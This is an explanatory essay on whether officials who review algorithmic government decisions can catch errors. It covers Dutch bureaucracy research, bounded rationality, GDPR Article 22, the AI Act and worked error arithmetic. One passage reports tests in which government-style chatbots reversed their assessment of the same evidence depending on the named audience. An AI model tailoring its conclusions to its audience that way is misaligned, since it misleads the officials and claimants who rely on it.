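# Human Review of Algorithmic Decisions in Government: How Far Limited Attention and Judgement Allow Officials to Check the Machine

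## Algorithmic governance and the official who reviews the machine

Algorithmic governance is the use of computed scores, flags, recommendations or decisions to exercise public authority. A tax office uses software to pick which returns its inspectors open. A police force sends patrols where a model predicts burglaries, and a welfare department uses a program to work out what a family should receive. In many of these arrangements, an official must approve the result before it takes effect and may change or reject it. Lawmakers and agencies often cite this reviewer as the public's protection against a computer's mistakes. How much protection a reviewer can give depends on what a person can notice, know and work out in the time available.

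Scholars often use the term more widely. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, define it as a form of social ordering that relies on coordination between actors, follows rules and incorporates "particularly complex computer-based epistemic procedures", meaning calculations that produce knowledge about people or things. Their definition covers the state, but also social media platforms that filter posts and companies that use ratings to manage couriers. They prefer "governance" to "regulation" because regulation implies a deliberate aim, and software also orders people's lives in ways nobody intended.

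Governing by algorithm also differs from regulating algorithms. Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, use "governance by algorithms" for the steering that software does and its effects on people, and "governance of algorithms" for the policies that shape and control the software. A model that flags a benefit claim as suspicious is an example of the first, and a statute that requires the agency to test the model is an example of the second. Human review involves both, because the rule that requires it regulates an algorithm, and the reviewer who follows the rule is part of the system that governs.

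### The administrative state

The administrative state consists of the agencies and officials who apply law and policy to individual cases under powers granted by legislation. Examples include tax authorities, immigration services and social security offices. Its power needs a justification because unelected officials make decisions that bind people. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) sets out the usual American justification. Congress cannot foresee every situation in a complicated and changing world, so it delegates authority to agencies, which build up expertise and can respond flexibly. Courts defer to agencies for much the same reason.

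Law professors Calo and Citron argue that automation can undermine this justification. In their leading example, from 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and hired a software company to build an algorithm to do it instead. The system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked and that they had missed errors the residents' side had found. A federal court ordered the agency to stop using it. Calo and Citron reason that if agencies hold power because of what their staff know, a system that nobody on the staff understands weakens an agency's claim to that power.

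Calo and Citron do not want agencies to give up technology, only to choose tools that add to their expertise. Having an expert check each output may keep expertise in the decision, but only if the reviewer understands enough about the output, or about the person concerned, to tell a bad result from a good one. The issue affects many agencies. Calo and Citron cite a 2020 survey by Engstrom and colleagues in which 64 US federal agencies, 45 per cent of those canvassed, were planning, piloting or using artificial intelligence or machine learning.

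### From the counter to the screen to the system

Officials worked with computers long before machine learning. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the standard account of what happened to their judgement, follows two Dutch agencies over several decades. It starts with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over benefits and penalties.

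Officials once decided whether a Dutch student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how their studies were going. They also gave girls less than boys because they reasoned that a girl could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for university too.

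Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Bovens and Zouridis explain that automation spread because automating one step forces the steps before it into a standard form. Letters with fixed wording need fixed categories of outcome, which need a standard assessment, which in turn needs the same data from everybody. By the early 1980s the officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they just pressed a button to accept. A new Act in 1986 laid down the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. About ten years later the typing began to disappear too, because students sent in their data electronically.

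The officer with the button is an early case of the reviewer. He was formally responsible for every grant, and had become a step in a production line. There was nothing mysterious about the software; volume and standard procedure were enough. (The remark about the button is a historical description, though, and not a count of how often officers rejected a proposal.)

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce or drop the case, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computers use the record to issue a fine. The fine for driving fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit is a fixed sum. Drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law removed it. No official sees the case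 unless the driver appeals, which few drivers do.

Bovens and Zouridis sort these stages into three types of bureaucracy:

| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Record data | Assess cases, with staff on a "virtual assembly line" | Carry out and control the whole process |
| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
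| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Room for judgement under the law | Ample | Little | None at the point of decision |

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decide which definition to use, how to make a vague word exact and how one process feeds another. In the student finance system, designers translated the travel-expense scheme into an algorithm in a way the administrative court rejected. One grants officer's odd reading of the rules harms only the students on his own list, but a designer's odd reading applies to every student in the country. A clerk who sees one file at a time has little chance of spotting the pattern.

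One advantage of automated decisions is that they do not depend on what an official happens to notice, such as who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Bovens and Zouridis limit their thesis to large "decision-making factories" that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way.

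*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Officials handled the remaining tax returns because fraud-risk rules had selected them. They handled the remaining child benefit cases because of a fraud flag or because a foreign element left the database short of information. Officials therefore see a selected group of cases, many of them already under suspicion. The paper also describes a newer profession, data analysts who search whole populations for patterns and risk categories and have ample discretion of their own.

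Other research suggests that discretion did not pass entirely from front-line officials to system designers. Zouridis and colleagues report that inspectors found ways to protect their discretion from the software, and that Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) concluded that front-line discretion had become hidden rather than moved elsewhere. Officials can sometimes influence a program's answer by changing what goes into it, even when they cannot change the answer directly.

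### Advice, automatic decisions and the software behind them

In decision support, a system gives a score or recommendation and an official makes the formal decision. Under full automation, the output takes effect without an official deciding the case, as with the Dutch speeding fine. One agency may use both, as the Dutch tax authority does when it settles most returns by computer and sends the flagged ones to staff. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) note in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that public bodies use artificial intelligence largely as decision support, especially when the consequences are serious, as with the risk scores that judges see in criminal cases. This is partly because of legal duties to keep a person involved. Formal decision support can still come close to full automation in practice, as it did for the students whose cases the grants officers handled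 in the 1980s.

How the software reaches its result also affects what a reviewer can check. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. In a hand-coded system, such as the Dutch grants program, people write the decision rules. Glass-box and black-box models both derive their rules from data, usually records of past cases, but a person can follow the workings only of a glass-box model. General-purpose systems include the large language models behind chatbots, which produce text on almost any subject. Agentic systems also carry out tasks in several steps.

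A reviewer can in principle check a hand-coded rule by comparing it with the statute. But thousands of interacting rules can be too many for anyone to keep in mind, and even a readable rule can do harm in practice. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six continuous months without work, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A learned model is harder to check. It may give a claim a high risk score because the claim resembles earlier ones that went wrong. No clause of any statute corresponds to that resemblance, so the reviewer's main recourse is to read the file and form a separate opinion.

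Research on government and AI often blurs the differences between kinds of system. Rystrøm and colleagues examined highly cited papers in the field and found that 31 per cent were motivated by a different kind of system from the one they studied, while 41 per cent drew conclusions more general than their system could support. A finding about reviewers who see a numerical risk score may not hold for reviewers who read a fluent paragraph.

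Governments are quickly adopting chatbots that write fluent text. Marsh (2026) describes several cases in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In summer 2025, the British government's own assistant, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week. By October officials were winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. The UK Ministry of Justice arranged with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. Switzerland has GovGPT, which runs on Meta's Llama model, and Hamburg has a similar tool named LLMoin.

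Officials use chatbots to look things up, summarise documents and develop ideas. These uses are very different from scoring claims, but they can still affect what a decision-maker believes. Marsh ran small tests with prompts that officials might write. In some, changing the named audience reversed the chatbot's assessment of the same evidence, even though the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. Marsh makes no claim about how often this happens. The problem would affect case review if an agency let a language model summarise the file, because the reviewer would be checking one program's recommendation against another program's summary of the facts.

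### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon's theory of decision-making helps explain the reviewer's limits, and it predates most of the machines under review. Simon trained as a political scientist and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations. Economists of his day relied on a figure called economic man, who surveys every option, knows what each would lead to and picks the best.

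Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, observed that any model of rational choice must take some things as given, such as the options open to the chooser and the payoff from each, and that the model's character comes mainly from these. He included the chooser's own limits among them. The version published in 1955 under the same title aims to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information people can get and the computing they can actually do, in the surroundings where they live. The theory covered officials from the start, since Simon said in the same passage that economic man's brother, "administrative man", needed the same drastic revision.

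Bounded rationality means that people choose sensibly within limits of knowledge, attention, time and computation. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that information about the alternatives takes resources to get and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions in advance, so people "satisfice", doing as well as they think possible instead of finding the best option. In the simplest version, a person decides what would be good enough, looks at the options one by one and stops at the first that qualifies. Someone selling a house does this when she accepts the first offer above a price she fixed beforehand, without needing to know what other buyers would have paid.

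Taking shortcuts does not make people lazy or foolish, since a shortcut can work well in some settings even if it works badly in others. If a reviewer has learned that a model is right about nearly every case, glancing at the file and confirming the result is a reasonable way to get through a crowded day, but it also lets the rare mistake through. Simon wrote long before officials used risk scores, and his theory does not predict how many mistakes a reviewer will miss. It does give a reason to expect that reviewers will economise on effort, and to ask what is lost when they do.

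### Correcting people with algorithms, and algorithms with people

The limits that Simon described are also a reason governments buy the software. Officials get tired, treat similar cases differently, and sometimes rely on stereotypes, such as the belief that girls can sew. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that algorithms come with a "promise of neutrality", in contrast to human intuition and its prejudices. Advocates of predictive policing in the United States presented it as an answer to racially discriminatory policing, and concern about biased judges helped to bring risk scores into criminal courts. Evidence then accumulated that algorithms trained on historical records can reproduce the discrimination in those records, and people settled on review by officials as the safeguard.

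Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that, with the rise of algorithmic governance, people regard human decision-makers as important safeguards against algorithmic bias, or "decisional mediators" between the output and the person it affects. They ask how far human cognitive limits allow officials to do this job, and they raise two doubts. Reviewers may defer to a computer despite contrary evidence (automation bias), or may follow its advice more readily when it fits a stereotype (selective adherence). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both in a series of experiments in the Netherlands.

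Officials' judgement was the reason for introducing the algorithm, yet the same officials now have to correct it. This can still work, because people and a program together can make better decisions than either alone if their errors fall in different places. A program applies the same threshold all day, which people find hard, but a nurse in Arkansas would have seen at once why a man had no foot problems. The case for review is strongest where the reviewer has information that the program lacks. It is much weaker where a model was trained on officials' own past decisions, because a reviewer who shares the old prejudice will find nothing odd in the output.

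An agency can also have a financial reason to keep human review short, even if it sincerely believes in review. Calo and Citron observe that under-resourced American agencies turned to automation in particular to contain costs. Careful checking takes staff time, which reduces the savings the software was supposed to bring.

A hypothetical benefits agency pays a monthly benefit to people on low incomes and has trained a model on several years of past claims. For each current claim, the model recommends continuing or stopping payment. An official sees the recommendation beside the claimant's file and either confirms it or overrides it by deciding differently. No payment stops until the official has acted, so this is decision support. The model can wrongly recommend stopping payment to someone who qualifies or continuing to pay someone who does not. The official can also err, by confirming a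 bad recommendation or overriding a good one.

An official with fifty claims to review in a working day of seven and a half hours has nine minutes for each. One claimant might be a woman whose bank record shows a large deposit in March. The model classifies the deposit as earnings and recommends stopping her benefit, but it was a loan repayment from her sister, as a letter near the back of the file explains. An official who suspected the letter was there could easily read it in nine minutes, but that is not enough time per claim to read every page of all fifty files in case one contains something similar.

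## What the law expects of a human reviewer

Legislators, judges and scholars expect a reviewer, such as the official who handles the claim with the March deposit, to correct the model's errors, stop it from discriminating, consider circumstances it leaves out, give reasons and take responsibility for the result. Some of these jobs are useful only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one, while others have value even when the review changes nothing.

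### The reviewer's jobs

A human reviewer's most obvious job is to correct errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives an example from migration control, where software searches airline passenger records for possible criminals. Its output is only a probability, so a police officer reviews the analysis before deciding whether to investigate a traveller further. The officer is also meant to counter bias in the software, which is harder to do from a single file. Both jobs protect people only if the reviewer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged.

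To take individual circumstances into account, a reviewer also needs accurate knowledge, though more about the person than about the model. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student looks after siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. They call this empathy and treat it as part of fairness, because rigid standards would have penalised the student for a hardship. An official can do the same only if the law allows it. Even a sympathetic clerk, for example, could not have lowered a Dutch speeding fine that the law had fixed.

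Reasons give the claimant something to dispute. If the letter stopping her benefit says that the agency counted a March deposit as earnings, she can reply that the deposit was a loan from her sister. A letter containing only a risk score gives her nothing to dispute. Reasons do not guarantee a correct decision, because an official can clearly explain a mistaken one. But to give reasons, the official must know why the case came out as it did, which can be hard to find out when the agency uses a machine-learning model.

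A program has no legal personality and cannot be liable for harm, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, so oversight makes a person or an organisation answerable for it. The wrong person may be held responsible. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, worries that agencies and vendors will instead blame the official. His example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted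 that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

Being heard has value even when the official finds no error. If the claimant explains the loan and still loses because the rules count loans as income, someone has at least considered her case. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and Binns (2020), who argues that individual justice needs human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context. Green also concedes, citing Huq (2020), that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. An agency could defend human review on grounds of dignity even if it rarely corrected anything. It would then have to give officials time to listen, because an official who confirms the result without opening the claimant's letter hasn't heard her or checked the decision.

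### Three kinds of rule

Green collected 41 policy documents on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. They consist of 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare. He looked for the central principle in each and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Type of document | Example |
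|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All proposed or enacted laws | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | One law, three pieces of guidance, ten documents on risk assessments | The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Loomis* ruling |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Two proposed or enacted laws, five pieces of guidance | Washington State's facial recognition law |

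Green found the documents by searching for recent laws, following academic and news coverage, and looking up tools that had already caused controversy. The counts therefore describe his collection, which dates from before 2022, not how common each rule is worldwide.

Laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions apply only when no human takes part. Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the person concerned certain protections. Twelve of these laws give people the right to have a human review the decision afterwards. Green objects that most high-stakes public algorithms have an official in the process, so such a law doesn't cover a judge who reads a risk score. An agency can also avoid the law by adding an official who approves everything. The right to a later review helps only people who know about it and can pursue it, and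 the review comes after the decision has done harm.

Defenders of controversial tools rely heavily on the discretion of the officials who use them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. The county tells critics that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they also exercised their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

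Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentences only by altering some of them, and is pointless if it may never do so. A defender of the court could fairly reply that judges weigh many pieces of evidence without letting any one settle the matter, but this still leaves the judge with no way to tell how much weight is too much.

Rules that require "meaningful" input are meant to exclude officials who approve everything. None of the seven documents defines the word precisely. Green identifies three expectations in them: reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the recommendation. Citing experiments, he argues that each is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

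Some of the guidance also treats a decision as automated if officials agree with the system too often, but an agreement rate alone is poor evidence of whether they are checking its outputs. If a model is right 98 times out of 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98 times, and a reviewer who never opens a file will agree 100 times. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which two outputs were wrong.

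The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and as effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. By this measure, a well-trained official with full authority would still fall short if the decisions got no better. The EDPS also recommends that organisations presume they are running an automated system if their officials rely heavily on its recommendations. But the EDPS presents this as practical advice and says it is not interpreting the law.

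### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping a benefit does.

The article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last of these, under which a legislature can let a tax authority settle returns by computer. In the contract and consent cases, the person may ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, legislation must provide the safeguards, so they can differ between countries.

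Article 22 does not describe a competent reviewer. The Article 29 Working Party, a former body of European data protection regulators, addressed this in its 2018 guidance. As Corrêa and colleagues report, it asked whether the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision", and contrasted this with a "token gesture". A junior official might lack the authority if a manager must sign off every override, or the competence if they have never learned what the score measures.

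The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. An agency can try to do this with job descriptions, training records and written procedures. Article 22 does not require it to test its officials by giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they find.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data and the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every instance. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter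 into a contract. It was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the duties of Article 22, while the lender would usually be unable to explain the score.

Corrêa and colleagues take the ruling to mean that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. Applying the ruling to government needs some argument, because the case concerned a private company and a loan contract. An immigration office that refuses nearly everyone another agency scores as high risk looks much like the lender. If one agency computes and reviews the score, there is no second organisation that could escape responsibility, and a court would have to examine directly whether the agency's officials decide anything.

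In an earlier ruling on airline passenger data, the Court required member states to give the officials who check individual matches "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support". An officer can learn from clear rules what to look for and when to discard a match, but may still fail to notice what the rules describe.

Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi warned that the rewrite could make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. EDRi also reported that the member states' first compromise text had dropped the rewrite. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on the wider data package on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook*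 (2026). Talks with the European Parliament would start only after its members had agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The package was therefore still a proposal, and the existing Article 22 still applied.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

While the GDPR regulates decisions made without a human, the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out what an organisation must provide so that a human can intervene. The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The hypothetical benefits agency's model would very probably count as high-risk.

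Article 14 requires the provider (whoever develops the system or markets it under its own name) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. This may not be enough, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify.

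For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have for each case. A benefits agency that allows nine minutes per claim therefore breaks no explicit limit, although a court might treat time as a form of support.

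Corrêa and colleagues criticise how the Act divides work between provider and deployer. The provider identifies the technical oversight measures, often without knowing where and on whom an agency will use the system. The agency knows the setting but mainly carries out the provider's measures. For instance, a provider in one country could design a warning for unusual income records without realising that many claimants in another country are paid in cash. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, which lets them learn from deployers, but the Act does not require the two to plan oversight together before first use.

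The Act also has no explicit requirement for organisational oversight, so Corrêa and colleagues fear that it will leave too much to the individual reviewer, whom they call the weakest link. They argue that an agency that is free to organise review should also have a duty to define the reviewer's tasks and test them first. This is their interpretation, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 states such a duty.

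The Act requires providers to document their assessment of the oversight measures a system needs. Public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems, and describe in it how they will implement human oversight. Regulators can see from these documents whether an agency has a plan for review, but neither document has to include a measurement of how many wrong outputs the agency's own officials catch.

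Most agencies do not yet have to follow these articles. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, education and credit assessment. For high-risk systems that fall under EU product legislation, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

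### The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, took a similar position under the old law, warning in 2020 guidance quoted by Green that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

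The 2025 Act also relaxes the restriction itself. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically if it informs the person, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and allows them to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims contain. The change weakens the incentive to employ a token reviewer, because an agency can decide without an official and offer a review afterwards. It also makes Green's objection to such reviews more pressing, since a claimant has to know that she can ask for one. The Act does not list the skills a reviewer needs or require a test of them, so the agency is bound only by its general duty to demonstrate compliance.

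Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stricter requirements for decisions with greater impact. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact needed "specific human intervention points", and a human had to make the final decision. The government has since amended the directive but kept the graded structure. The original 2019 directive also required training for staff who worked with higher-impact systems and, at the highest level, a way to verify that they had completed it. Verifying training goes beyond what Article 22 requires, but officials who complete the training can still miss relevant evidence.

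The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. A system can fall into this category even if an official signs off on each decision, whereas Article 22 does not cover decisions with real human involvement. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, monitor it afterwards, provide suitable human oversight, and ensure that its operators are adequately trained and assessed. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

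Assessing operators comes closer than the European rules to proving that reviewers can do their job. But the agency designs and judges the assessment itself, and an operator could pass by showing that they understand the software, without having to find a wrong output.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the US states building human review and impact assessments into their rules for public-sector AI. Montana's House Bill 178, which became law in 2025, requires a human in an appropriate responsible position to review certain decisions and recommendations that government AI systems produce. A senior official may have the authority to disagree with a system but still lack the knowledge or time to check it. Spatola warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment".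 He wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect a model's failures after repeated use, and to check whether careful review is realistic under the time pressure they face.

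## When human review reduces errors: the arithmetic

An agency that tests its reviewers, as Spatola recommends, has to measure two rates. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The agency also needs to estimate *e*, the share of all the model's outputs that are wrong. It can then calculate whether review leaves fewer errors than the model would make alone.

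### The break-even point

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency has 10,000 claims and a model that is 95 per cent accurate. The model gets 500 claims wrong and 9,500 right. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40 per cent corrects 200 errors and leaves 300. If the reviewer also changes 5 per cent of the correct outputs, that creates 475 new errors. The agency ends up with 775 errors, 275 more than without review. With a false override rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer creates only 95 new errors and the total falls to 395.

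For each claim, review removes *h* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). The number of errors therefore falls only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), which is the same as *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

For a model that is 95 per cent accurate, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. To reduce errors, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. The ratio is 8 for the reviewer who made things worse and 40 for the one who improved them. The break-even ratio rises with the model's accuracy, from 4 for a model that is right 80 per cent of the time to 99 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

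| Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Claims overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 40% | 5% | 200 | 475 | 675 | 775 |
| 40% | 1% | 200 | 95 | 295 | 395 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 50 | 247 | 297 | 697 |

The reviewers in the last two rows both override about 3 per cent of claims, but one leaves 395 errors and the other 697. An agency that only counts overrides can't tell them apart. It could do so by having experienced staff re-examine a sample of the overridden claims to estimate what share of the overrides were right. Review reduces errors only if that share is more than half, and it is 68 per cent for the better reviewer and 17 per cent for the worse one. Finding out how many errors the reviewers missed takes more work, because the better reviewer's 300 missed errors are spread among 9,705 confirmed claims.

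In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10 per cent of the correct outputs. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if more than about 18.5 per cent of the outputs were wrong. But the experts didn't always act on their doubts. They revised their own ratings almost as often when the system was right (17 per cent) as when it was wrong (21 per cent). An agency should therefore calculate the catch rate from officials' final decisions rather than from the errors they notice.

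### When one error is worse than another

So far a wrongly stopped benefit and a wrongly continued one have counted the same. Many people would say that leaving a family without income does more harm than paying one claim too many. Suppose that the agency treats wrongly stopping a benefit as five times as bad as wrongly continuing one, and that 5 per cent of the model's recommendations to stop and 5 per cent of its recommendations to continue are wrong.

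If a wrongful stop counts five times as much as a wrongful payment, the break-even ratio depends on what the model recommends. When it recommends stopping a benefit, catching an error prevents a wrongful stop and a false override causes a wrongful payment, so the ratio falls from 19 to 3.8. When it recommends continuing, a false override takes money from someone who qualifies, and the ratio rises to 95. The reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and overrides 5 per cent of correct recommendations is therefore useful for recommendations to stop but harmful for recommendations to continue. Among 2,000 recommendations to stop, this reviewer would prevent 40 wrongful stops, equivalent to 200 wrongful payments, and cause 95 wrongful payments. Even the better reviewer, with a ratio of 40, would do harm by checking recommendations to continue.

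The agency might reasonably decide to review only the recommendations to stop. But the factor of five is a judgement about what the public owes to claimants and taxpayers, so it can't be derived from data on reviewers.

### Minutes per claim

Reviewing 10,000 claims takes 500 hours at 3 minutes each, 1,500 hours at the nine minutes available to the official with fifty claims a day, and 5,000 hours at 30 minutes each. Suppose 500 of the machine's decisions are wrong, and a 3-minute review catches 40 per cent of them but wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct ones. The review then corrects 200 errors and introduces 95, a net reduction of 105, at a little under five hours each. If a 30-minute review would double the catch rate without changing the false override rate, the extra 4,500 hours would remove another 200 errors, at 22.5 hours each. An agency could find that worthwhile for wrongful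 stops but not for small overpayments.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out a similar trade-off for an AI reviewer that checks financial briefs drafted by another AI. The experiment, which involved no human reviewers, counted a full check as 27 minutes of work and a missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check saved time on average only if the error rate was above 4.5 per cent. The AI reviewer checked more when the experimenters gave it a higher error rate, but not in the pattern the theory predicted.

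An agency can also spend its hours on fewer claims. Suppose it can identify 1,000 claims in which 25 per cent of the outputs are wrong. The break-even ratio for this group is 3, so even the reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 5 per cent of right ones reduces errors, correcting 100 and adding about 38. The agency's total falls from 500 errors to about 438. At 30 minutes a claim, the work takes 500 hours, the same as spending 3 minutes on every claim the agency handles. But the other 250 wrong outputs lie outside the group and go unreviewed.

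*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports how long reviewers take to check cases in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In some states, experienced staff double-check caseworkers' decisions before any benefit goes out. In one state, they took under 5 minutes to check a case for income errors alone, and timing exercises suggested about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

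Chohlas-Wood then simulated ways of organising these checks. In the simulation, searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting the errors there. Checking a discrepancy that a language model has already flagged takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time. Of 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more, 25 got below 6 per cent when reviewers took the riskiest cases first, and 26 did when reviewers also had the flags. Where both methods succeeded, reviewing by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much. But the correction rates are assumptions, and the false override rate is zero, meaning the simulated reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one. Any review that corrects an error therefore reduces the total. A real agency should expect a smaller reduction than the simulation shows.

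Overrides can also be scarce. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker in a homelessness service who can override the standard recommendation only a fixed number of times, because places in transitional housing are limited. The best policy is to override only if the gain exceeds the expected value of saving the override for a later household. A caseworker who follows this policy will knowingly leave some poor recommendations in place, so a low catch rate doesn't always mean that the reviewer failed to notice the errors.

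### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

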